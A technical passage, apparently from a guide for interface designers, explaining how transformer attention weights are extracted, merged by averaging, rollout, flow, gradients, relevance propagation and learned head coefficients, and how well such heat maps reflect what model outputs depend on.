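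A new architecture does not guarantee that a model has no attention sinks, however. The evidence on gates covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and many current models accept far longer ones. Some models, including DeepSeek-V4, have a sink parameter, an extra slot that can take up unneeded attention. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention. Punctuation marks can also act as local sinks. Designers therefore need to measure sinks in the model they display.

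Hiding the first token can make a head's other weights look larger than they are. Suppose a head at "cabinets" gives 0.80 to the opening "the", 0.12 to "key" and 0.08 to "cabinets". If a screen hides "the" and rescales the remaining weights to 0.60 and 0.40, the head seems to read mainly from "key", although four-fifths of its attention went to a token that probably added little. A screen that hides the sink should keep the original weights or state the share it removed. Gates need similar care, because the weights of a head whose gate is almost closed look just like those of an active head.

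### Positions that no longer stand for their words

After a few layers, the vector at a position also holds information from other words. Attention rollout follows the paths this information can take but can't show what moved along them. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the information directly in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic.

HeadVis is an interactive tool for specialists. It starts with a scatter plot of all the heads, which users can arrange by layer or by measures such as how often a head copies earlier text. Clicking on a head shows passages where it is most active, drawn from a large dataset, with each token colored by its highest attention weight. To help users see why one token attends to another, the tool breaks the attention score down into pairs of features, one from each token. These features are the same kind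 of component that Solinsky and Pakhomov removed and inserted. A similar breakdown shows what the head copies.

In a poem, for example, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The features showed that it was matching sounds. The line break's position encoded that the previous line ended in an "ee" sound, which let the head match the rhyme. A heat map would have shown the strong attention to the line break but not the reason for it.

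#### The head that attended to "a"

In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the middle layers gave most of its attention at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The two words have no obvious connection.

Luger and colleagues had already found that this head often links a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They reported results for 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The features suggested that the head was doing something similar here. The strongest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a".

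The Zambia feature at "a" came from the name of Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit also mentioned in the text. An earlier head attended from "a" to that name and wrote Zambia features into the vector at "a", where the later head read them.

To test this account, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The weight was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median across the other 51 African countries was 0.27. That median is well above 0.08, as their account predicts, but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight. They call the Zambia feature a partial cause and say they only partially understand this head. They measured the change in attention but not in the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the link affected what the model wrote next.

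This case is awkward for a designer because the display would be accurate. The head did give 0.87 of its attention to the position of "a". But a reader who concluded that the word "a" mattered would be wrong, and could not discover the mistake from the attention weights.

### One head, several roles

Another head in the same model shows why role labels are risky. Earlier work had identified it as a head that helps to measure line width, in part by attending from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at its activity across ordinary text, they found two more behaviors:

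- In years that the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
- In long words that the model splits up, such as "interpret" and "ability", it often attends from the later part to the earlier one.

The head's internal activity fell into three separate clusters that matched these behaviors, so Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the behaviors are distinct. Their description of the first behavior was still too broad. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the behavior had seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had shown this limit.

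A label such as "line-width head" is therefore accurate only for some inputs. In a history essay, the head might be joining the parts of "1776" while the interface labels it as measuring line width. A merged score built from heads chosen by role has the same weakness, because a head chosen for one behavior also adds attention from its other behaviors.

Some heads have only one role. Earlier work had found a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think it has a single, more general role, finding the content that the model is about to repeat, though they aren't fully convinced.

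Describing what a head does in the text on the screen, such as "Here, this head links the two parts of a year," is safer than giving it a general label. A general label needs evidence from ordinary text as well as from the task where researchers first noticed the head, and it should specify the kind of input it applies to.

### What an ablation adds

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, treats interventions such as ablation as the gold standard for finding which parts of a model matter, but notes that they take a lot of computing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) finds that the common practice of setting one head's output to zero supports a causal claim only under certain conditions.

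To ablate a head, the programmer has to remove its output before the layer combines it with the output of the other heads. A natural way to write the code is to zero part of the combined output, but that removes a bit of every head. The measure also has to be sensitive enough. If an ablation lowers the model's probability of writing "is" from 0.99 to 0.60, a test that records only the chosen word will show no change. Finally, removing the head should have a larger effect than removing comparable heads, on texts that weren't used to choose the head.

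The table below applies these limits to the cabinets example, with invented figures.

| Claim on the screen | Can the interface make it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In this head, 'cabinets' gives half of its attention to the position of 'key'." | Yes, from attention alone | It names the head and refers to a position, not to a word's influence |
| "In 870 of 1,000 news sentences, this head attended mostly to the previous token." | Yes, from attention alone | It counts a pattern in a stated sample and claims no effect on the output |
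| "Without this head, the probability of 'is' falls from 0.90 to 0.70." | With an ablation | The ablation has to remove this head alone |
| "This head helps to choose the verb in sentences of this type." | With an ablation | The effect has to exceed that of comparable heads on new sentences |
| "The choice of 'is' depended on the word 'key'." | With an ablation | The test has to replace the word in the input, since its position may hold other information |
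| "The darkest words are the reasons for the answer." | No | Very different weights can give the same prediction, and the darkest token may be a sink |
| "The unshaded words did not matter." | No | A small weight can multiply a long vector, and a word's content can arrive through another position |
| "This is the head that finds the subject." | No | The head may do something else in other texts |
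| "The model attended to the right passage, so the answer is correct." | No | Neither attention nor an ablation tests whether an answer is true |

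## Merging heads and layers with attention weights alone

Merging the attention weights directly takes the least computation of any way to get one score per token. The designer extracts the weights, merges the heads within each layer and then merges the layers, without measuring how any head affects the output. The score therefore shows only where the model attended, not what the answer depended on.

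### Extracting the weights

Even this step is impossible for many products, because providers of closed models generally return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. Luger and colleagues could examine heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 because they work for the company that makes it. A designer without such access could run the same text through an open model, but those weights would describe the open model, so using them to explain the closed model's answer would be misleading. The designer can still remove parts of the closed model's input and at least see whether the answer changes.

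Open models don't always return attention weights either. Fast attention code is usually fused: it computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum together in small blocks and never stores the whole matrix. When the software returned no weights, *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, ran the same text through the model again with explicit ("eager") code that builds the matrix. Under a causal mask, one run over the prompt and the finished answer gives the rows for every token, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The text has to match the original exactly, including any hidden instructions the product adds to the prompt.

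Some layers have no attention matrix. Linear-attention layers, for example, keep a running summary of the earlier text instead of a weight for each pair of tokens. The same study recorded only five full-attention layers per model. A score merged from only the full-attention layers leaves out any information the other layers moved between positions, and the interface should display that limitation.

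Storage limits what the designer can keep. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 matrices per input. For a text of 4,096 tokens in 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, the total is

32 × 32 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 34 GB

The row at a single position takes only about 8 MB across all heads, but it doesn't show how information reached the other positions in earlier layers. Rollout needs the full matrices to trace this. The program can average the heads of each layer as soon as it has computed them, which leaves about 1 GB for all 32 layers. The separate heads can't be recovered from the average, but also keeping their rows for the position in question takes little extra memory.

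### Merging the heads within a layer

Most merging methods average the heads. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which introduced attention rollout, does this "for simplicity". Averaging conveniently keeps the sum of each row at 1, but it treats every head as equally important. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which learns a separate coefficient for each head, describes averages over all heads and layers as sometimes "quite inaccurate" for finding what an answer depended on.

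Suppose a model reads its answer from a separate read-out token, as BERT classifiers do. In one layer, two heads divide the read-out token's attention between "key", "cabinets" and the read-out token itself:

Head 1: [0.2, 0.4, 0.4]
Head 2: [0, 1, 0]
Mean: [0.1, 0.7, 0.2]

The mean weight on "cabinets" is 0.70. Two heads that each gave it 0.70 would have the same mean, so the reader can't tell whether the heads agreed. The designer can avoid this by also storing the range (here 0.40 to 1.00) or the number of heads in which "cabinets" comes first.

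Averaging also makes attention look more diffuse than it is. In the earlier example, two heads favored different nouns, but their average gave each noun 0.45. *Counting on Thinking* therefore measured how widely each head spread its attention before averaging any heads.

A mean of attention weights can't show that heads oppose each other, because the weights are never negative. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined a conflict between a factual answer and a counterfactual one. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly promoted the counterfactual answer, while one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 strongly supported the factual one. Both groups would add shading to a merged heat map, so a reader would see which words received attention but not that the heads favored different answers.

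Taking the maximum across heads instead preserves strong links that only one head has. In the example, the maximum is [0.2, 1.0, 0.4], which adds up to 1.6, so the numbers are no longer shares of a total. The maximum doesn't show how many heads have a link, and a single head with an attention sink is enough to give the sink token the darkest shade. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of heads, so scores from models of different sizes aren't comparable.

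The designer can also keep only some heads. *Counting on Thinking* ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the relevant letters in a set of training examples, and kept the smallest group that accounted for at least 90% of it. It did this because averaging all heads would have mixed attention to the letters with attention that served other purposes. This method suits a question about where the model reads the letters, but it doesn't establish that the chosen heads affect the answer. Because the selection favors heads that attend to the expected tokens, the merged map will probably highlight those tokens.

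Some evidence suggests that selecting heads helps. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) divided heads into those that attend mostly to nearby text and those that attend to distant text, then used their attention maps to decide which tokens to reward during training. Maps from the matching groups led to better models than maps from all heads, by 2.6 points on average for the best method. However, the comparison only tested the maps in training, and nobody had to interpret them.

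Selecting heads by ablation can underestimate a head's importance, because a backup head may take over when researchers switch the first one off. *HydraHead* (2026) finds that this makes the ranks of individual heads noisy, even when the selected group as a whole is robust. Such a ranking therefore doesn't justify a screen that names "the three most important heads."

### Merging the layers

How the layers are merged can determine which word ranks highest. The example needs a second layer to show this. All the numbers are invented, and the read-out row in layer 2 is the mean of the two heads above.

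| | key | cabinets | read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1, key** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Layer 1, cabinets** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Layer 1, read-out** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Layer 2, read-out** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the designer shows only the last layer, "cabinets" has the higher weight, 0.70 to 0.10. Showing only that layer works if the vector at each position still represents its original word. The vector at "cabinets" doesn't, because in layer 1 that position put 90% of its attention on "key".

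The mean of the two read-out rows is [0.25, 0.45, 0.30], so "cabinets" still has the largest weight. Averaging the layers treats them as separate views of the same words and ignores the order in which information moves through them.

#### Rollout

Rollout follows the paths through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema include the residual connection, so a layer turns its incoming vectors V into V + AV = (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

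Ã = 0.5A + 0.5I

The rollout of a model with L layers is the product of these matrices, with the last layer first:

R = Ã_L · Ã_(L−1) · … · Ã₁

In the example, the adjusted rows of layer 1 are [1, 0, 0] for "key", [0.45, 0.55, 0] for "cabinets" and [0.20, 0.10, 0.70] for the read-out token. The adjusted read-out row of layer 2 is [0.05, 0.35, 0.60]. To get the score for "key", multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths:

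- through the position of "key": 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- through the position of "cabinets": 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575
- through the read-out position: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

The total is about 0.33. "Cabinets" gets 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.10 ≈ 0.25, and the read-out token keeps the remaining 0.42. "Key" now scores higher than "cabinets", mainly because rollout assigns it much of the attention that went to the position of "cabinets".

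Rollout assumes that attention weights measure how much information moves, ignoring the length and direction of the vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. It also assumes that the residual connection always contributes exactly half. That last assumption can change the winner. If attention's share is λ and the residual's share is 1 − λ in both layers, the scores in the example are

key = 0.5λ + 0.31λ²
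cabinets = 0.9λ − 0.79λ²

"Cabinets" leads whenever λ is below about 0.36. With λ = 0.2, it scores 0.15 and "key" scores 0.11. A designer who reports "key" as the winner is therefore assuming something about the residual connection that can't be checked from the attention weights.

Rollout can also show part of the disagreement between heads. Abnar and Zuidema suggest keeping the heads of one layer separate while averaging the heads in the layers below it. In the example, head 1 of layer 2 gives "key" 0.33 and "cabinets" 0.18, while head 2 gives each word about 0.33. The merged map would not show that the lead for "key" comes entirely from head 1.

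#### Maximum flow

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in the same paper, uses the same adjusted weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. The score of a token is the largest amount that could flow between it and the read-out token in the last layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow takes the smallest weight on a path where rollout takes the product:

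key: min(0.05, 1) + min(0.35, 0.45) + min(0.60, 0.20) = 0.60
cabinets: min(0.35, 0.55) + min(0.60, 0.10) = 0.45

Adding up the paths works here because they share no pipes. In deeper models the paths overlap, so the program has to solve a maximum-flow problem.

The scores are upper limits for each token considered separately, so an interface should not show them as percentages. The read-out token also scores 0.60, which brings the sum of the three scores to 1.65. Computing a single flow for all tokens together would make their shares add up to the total, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that this problem often has several solutions. In the example, the largest joint flow is 1.00, and "key" could receive anything from 0.05 to 0.60 of it. Two programs could therefore draw different but correct heat maps from the same weights. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht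 add a term to the problem so that it has only one solution. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, avoid the ambiguity by computing a separate flow for each token, as in the calculation above.

Flow also takes more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation grows as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. A text ten times as long therefore takes about 100 times as much computation with rollout and 10,000 times as much with flow. Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping or averaging some layers, or grouping tokens such as "predict" and "ed", but these shortcuts add assumptions.

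The table compares the methods on the example.

| Method | key | cabinets | read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Mean of the layers | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Maximum flow | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

### How well the merged scores did in tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on sentences like "the key to the cabinets". They trained a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads and no causal mask to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared the result with the attention scores.

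For the last layer, the average rank correlation with this ablation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as much as rollout over all six layers. In this model, most of the improvement over last-layer raw attention therefore didn't require following paths through the layers, perhaps because each position in the first layer still represents its own word.

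Even on this task, the maps didn't always single out the right word. In one sentence with the subject "article" and the later noun "systems", changing "article" to its plural flipped the model's decision, but rollout and flow gave relatively high scores to both nouns. A reader who saw both words shaded dark could not tell that the subject had determined the verb.

The advantage almost disappeared in a larger pretrained model. On 100 examples, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge sentiment. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but the same comparison on the small model had given 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. The high correlations from the verb task are therefore weak evidence about other models and tasks.

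In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa models to detect biased news sentences and checked whether attention picked out the words that experts had marked as biased. They measured the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Last-layer attention scored between 0.47 and 0.58, and rollout between 0.43 and 0.52. Half of the models had extra training to direct last-layer attention to the marked words, but their last-layer attention still scored only 0.48 to 0.58.

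This tests plausibility, since a model may rely on words that the experts didn't mark. The formula in Chen and colleagues' paper also multiplies the layers in the opposite order to Abnar and Zuidema's. If Chen and colleagues' code does the same, their rollout scores don't test the original method.

### Text-generating models and the first token

All of these tests used models without a causal mask. In text-generating models, the mask also biases rollout's scores toward the beginning of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema had predicted.

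A three-token example shows why. Each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. With the usual half share for the residual connection, the first token's rollout score at the last position is 0.17 after one layer, 0.73 after six and 0.94 after twelve. The score rises even though no head favors the first token, because that token can attend only to itself. Any score that reaches it stays there, while the later tokens pass on part of theirs in every layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that each token's context converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, regardless of what the text means. Attention sinks can add to the effect.

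In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout's scores with the influence of tokens on the output, measured mainly with gradients. They tested ten text-generating models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text. In the examples they plot, influence was high at both ends of the text and lower in the middle. When rollout gave the residual connection a fixed half share, its scores would have had to move an average of 60% of the text's length to match the measured influence. Without the residual connection, they would have had to move only slightly more, 62%.

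They then replaced the fixed half with a share measured in each layer:

λ = (length of output + length of attention's contribution − length of input) / (2 × length of output)

If the input has length 9, attention adds a contribution of length 3, and the output has length 10, then λ = (10 + 3 − 9) / 20 = 0.2. A small λ keeps more of the score at its current position, which shifts the map toward recent tokens. With measured shares, the average distance fell from 60% to 9%.

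This is good evidence against the fixed half, but it is not yet a method that a product could use. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over many texts and replaced the models' raw attention with matrices built to isolate the effect of position. They predicted the average influence of each position, whereas a user wants to know the influence of the words in one particular text.

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested rollout on individual inputs to text-generating models. Their own method, AtMan, weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures how the answer's probability changes. They compared the methods on photographs where people had outlined the objects and on paragraphs where people had marked the answer to a question. Precision is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the marked area. Recall is the average score inside that area, as a percentage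 of the map's highest score.

| Test | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Rollout | 43.6 | 1.3 |
| Photographs | AtMan | 65.5 | 13.7 |
| Paragraphs | Rollout | 23.1 | 53.4 |
| Paragraphs | AtMan | 73.7 | 93.4 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, AtMan's recall on photographs is 15.7.)

Rollout did worse on the photographs than the table suggests. The outlined objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a map that shaded everything equally would have had a precision of about 56. The very low recall fits what Deiseroth and colleagues saw in the maps, which put most of the score on the last two patches of the image. They suspect the causal mask was responsible. Removing the last patch raised the scores but left the map unable to show anything there. On the paragraphs, rollout was far better than equal shading, which would have had a precision of roughly 2, but well behind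 AtMan. These labels also reflect human judgment, so the test can't show which map was more faithful.

The distortion can appear at either end of the input, so a designer should check for it before showing a map. One way is to make all the weights that the mask allows equal and run the same merging method. Any pattern in the resulting map comes from the method and the mask. Metzger and colleagues apply a similar idea to flow. They divide each token's score by a number that depends on its position, chosen so that equal weights give every token the same score. This correction removes the average effect of position but does not turn attention into a measure of influence.

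### The same map for every answer

Rollout and flow never use the model's output. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.55 and "are" 0.45. Both probabilities come from the same vector at the same position, so a screen with the buttons "Why 'is'?" and "Why not 'are'?" would show the same map for both. Similarly, a classifier's map doesn't distinguish the words that raised a risk score from the words that lowered it.

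Deiseroth and colleagues tried to make rollout specific to an answer by appending the answer to the prompt and using only the attention from the added tokens. This produces different maps for different answers, but the attention at an added word belongs to the step that predicts the word after it. If the prompt becomes "the key to the cabinets is", the attention row at "is" shows what the model attended to after "is" was in place. To show the attention behind the choice of "is", an interface would have to show the row at "cabinets", which is the same row it would show for "are".

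## Weighting heads by their effect on the output

Suppose a model answers a question from three passages, and three heads divide their attention among them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head A** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Head B** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Head C** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| **Plain mean** | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
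| **Weighted 0.90, 0.05, 0.05** | 0.64 | 0.195 | 0.165 |

The plain mean ranks passage 3 first. But if the answer depends far more on head A than on the other two, head A should count for more. With coefficients of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, passage 1 comes first. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so the ranking on the screen depends on how the coefficients are derived. Researchers have derived them from the length of the vectors that heads add, from gradients and from ablations.

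### Weighting by vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues replace each attention weight with the length of the vector it contributes:

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the program can add the heads' weighted vectors for token j and then measure the length of the sum. Heads that contribute longer vectors affect the score more. If two heads contribute equally long vectors in opposite directions, the link scores 0. The calculation needs the model's value and output matrices as well as its attention weights.

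*GlobEnc* (2022) extends this to the residual connection and the layer normalizations, then merges the layers by rollout. It measures the residual connection's share in each layer instead of fixing it at half. In the models studied, the two normalizations in each layer counteract each other, so a method that includes only one would be inaccurate.

Both methods measure the size of a token's contribution but not its effect on the output. A length is never negative, so it can't show whether the token made an output word more or less likely. Neither formula includes the output, so "is" and "are" still get the same map.

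*DecompX* (2023) gets around this by keeping the vectors themselves. It splits the vector at each position into one part per input token,

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

and carries the parts through every layer, including the feed-forward networks, to the classifier at the end. There, each part becomes a contribution to the logit of a class, which is the class's score before softmax. For the cabinets example, a logit of 1.0 for "singular" might consist of +1.2 from "key", −0.5 from "cabinets" and +0.3 from the other tokens. These scores are specific to one output and can be negative. However, nobody can split a nonlinear step exactly among the tokens, so the shares partly depend on the rule the method uses. DecompX also needs access to all of the model's internal computations.

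### Weighting by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. They multiply weights by gradients, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

Ā = meanₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺), with ∇A = ∂y/∂A

Here y is the model's score for the class or word to be explained, ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. To merge the layers, the program starts with the identity matrix R and updates it at each layer:

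R ← R + Ā · R

The read-out token's row in the final R contains the scores. The method needs the attention matrices and one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that computes gradients in training.

Gradients add the direction that vector lengths lack. For a single head, the product of weight and gradient is

αᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂αᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) · g

where g is the gradient of y with respect to the head's output at position i. A long vector that has no bearing on "is" scores high by length but 0 here. An attention sink with a very short vector also scores close to 0, however large its weight. And because y can be any output, "is" and "are" get different maps. For the question "Why 'is' and not 'are'?", the designer can use the difference between their logits as y.

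Setting negative products to zero, though, can make attention that worked against the answer look like support for it. Suppose the gradients for passage 3 are 0 in head A, −1 in head B and 0.5 in head C. The products are 0, −0.80 and 0.35, with a mean of −0.15, so attention to passage 3 worked against the answer overall. After the −0.80 becomes 0, the mean is 0.12, and the screen would shade passage 3 lightly as support.

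Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, tried keeping the negative products in an image classifier. In pictures of two animals, the animal being explained got positive scores and the other got negative scores, whereas the original method often gave both animals some positive scores. In pictures with a single object, keeping the negative products produced maps that missed parts of the object. Giving the classifier a second class to contrast with the first improved these maps. Using absolute values instead produced maps that didn't distinguish the classes. The evidence consists of example images, which show a plausible benefit from negative scores but don't establish that the maps are more faithful.

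### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the parts of the previous layer, then repeats this until it reaches the input. The total stays the same at every layer:

Σ R(layer l) = Σ R(layer l + 1) = … = y

If a model computes y = a + b, with a = 3 and b = −1, its output is 2. Each term receives a share of the output in proportion to its value, so a receives 2 × 3/2 = 3 and b receives 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. The negative share shows that b lowered the output.

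*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this procedure to score heads, stopping before it reached the input. Scoring each token requires rules for every operation in a transformer, and those rules took longer to develop. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that multiplying each input by its gradient doesn't preserve the total in attention heads, so some heads can count for too much or too little. It proposed a rule that preserves the total. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of the procedure for transformers left out the feed-forward networks.

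AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules designed for transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives the efficient form:

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃ₓ z

where z is the output to be explained, x is the input, and ∇̃ is a gradient with modified rules for attention, normalization and nonlinear steps. One backward pass gives every input number a score. Adding up the scores in a token's vector gives a signed score for the token, specific to the chosen output.

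The program has to follow every operation between input and output. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes running the model, taking the graph of operations that the software recorded, and tracing it backward from the output. The method therefore can't be used on closed models. Its result also differs from an attention view, because it gives each token a score but doesn't show which head attended to it.

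### Learning one coefficient per head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, keeps the attention weights and learns from ablations how much each head should count. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), dates from April 2025. It gives each head a single coefficient θ and reuses it for every new text. A source can be a token, a sentence or a passage, and its score is

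score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to source s. The program adds this up over the tokens of the source and averages it over the tokens of the generated sentence. In the three-passage example, the coefficients 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 play the role of θ.

To learn the coefficients, the program takes an answer the model generated and removes each source with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to it. It then records the new probability p of a sentence in the answer. After doing this many times for many answers, it adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the remaining sources correlates as closely as possible with log(p / (1 − p)). The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as plain averaging. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used 2,000 prompts with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model.

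In one example, a model was given a report on an American football game and asked how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. The model answered 21 yards and listed his three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly these numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. The plain average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, but AT2 highlighted tokens related to the answer.

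The coefficients are specific to each model, so a designer who switches models has to fit them again. The coefficients with the largest magnitude were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Two measures of a good ranking

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry evaluate the scores with two measures. One, the top-k drop, is how much the log-probability of the generated text Y falls when the k sources with the highest scores are removed. ContextCite also uses this drop in log-probability.

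The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates the scores of all the sources. The program removes random sets of sources and records the probability of Y after each removal. It predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between the recorded probabilities and the predictions, so an LDS of 1 means the scores put all the removals in the right order.

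In the three-passage example, suppose the answer has a probability of 0.60 with all the passages, and three ablations give these results:

| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Prediction, plain mean | Prediction, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.467 | 0.835 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.805 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.700 | 0.360 |

The plain mean ranks passage 3 first. Removing it lowers the probability only to 0.55, so the top-1 drop is log(0.60 / 0.55) ≈ 0.09. The weighted scores rank passage 1 first, and removing that gives log(0.60 / 0.04) ≈ 2.71. The weighted predictions are in the same order as the probabilities, for an LDS of 1, while the plain mean gets −0.5. (A real test would use many more than three ablations.)

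The top-k drop suits a screen that highlights a few passages. If the screen shades every passage, the LDS is more informative, because readers will also compare the lighter shades.

#### Results and cost

The comparison covered two tasks. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions from documents or summarized news articles, using the CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO datasets. The second task was to find which parts of a reasoning model's intermediate text had influenced its final answer. It used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B and the DROP and Global Opinions QA datasets. The comparison used 400 examples per dataset.

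On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and a simple gradient method that adds up the absolute gradients of each source's tokens. AT2 performed about as well as the method from ContextCite, which uses many ablations to fit new scores for each answer. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did quite poorly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

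On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 scored a new answer in less than half the time of one run of the model, even when it had to recompute attention weights that fast attention code hadn't stored. A backward pass took more than eight times as long as AT2. The per-answer method needed at least 32 runs per answer for similar quality, so AT2 makes up for its 64,000 training runs after about 2,000 answers.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used the scores to remove less important passages from HotpotQA prompts before asking the model again. This improved the answers more than using scores from plain averaging or from 32 ablations per answer. The improvement is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the scores are faithful, because a model could rely on a passage that makes its answer worse.

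#### What AT2 can't show

The scores simply add up, so they can't represent two passages that state the same fact and can stand in for each other.

AT2 is also only partly specific to an output. Each generated sentence gets its own map because the program uses that sentence's attention rows. But like rollout, AT2 gives the same scores for "is" and "are" as the next word after "cabinets", a limitation that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry acknowledge.

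A coefficient can be negative, so in principle a passage can get a negative score. But a head has the same coefficient wherever it attends. If it attends to both a passage that supports the answer and one that contradicts it, both scores move in the same direction. The tests did not measure whether the signs were right.

AT2 learned from ablations and was also tested on them, while averaging and gradients had no such training. This comparison is fair if the interface is meant to show how the answer would change without a passage. It provides little evidence on other questions, such as how the model found the answer.

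### The faithfulness violation test

A token can matter because it lowers the probability of an answer, and a reader who sees it shaded will assume the opposite. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this happens. They took the token x* with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its prediction when they replaced or removed the token:

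ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation has the wrong sign and counts as a violation. Tokens were removed in three ways, and the results were averaged to limit the effect of damaged inputs.

The table gives their averages for two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The last column is the average loss of confidence after removing between 5% and 50% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones. A larger loss means that the method found tokens that supported the prediction.

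| Method | Violation rate | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Attention × vector length, last layer | 0.423 | 0.146 |
| Input × gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Relevance propagation, last layer | 0.461 | 0.148 |
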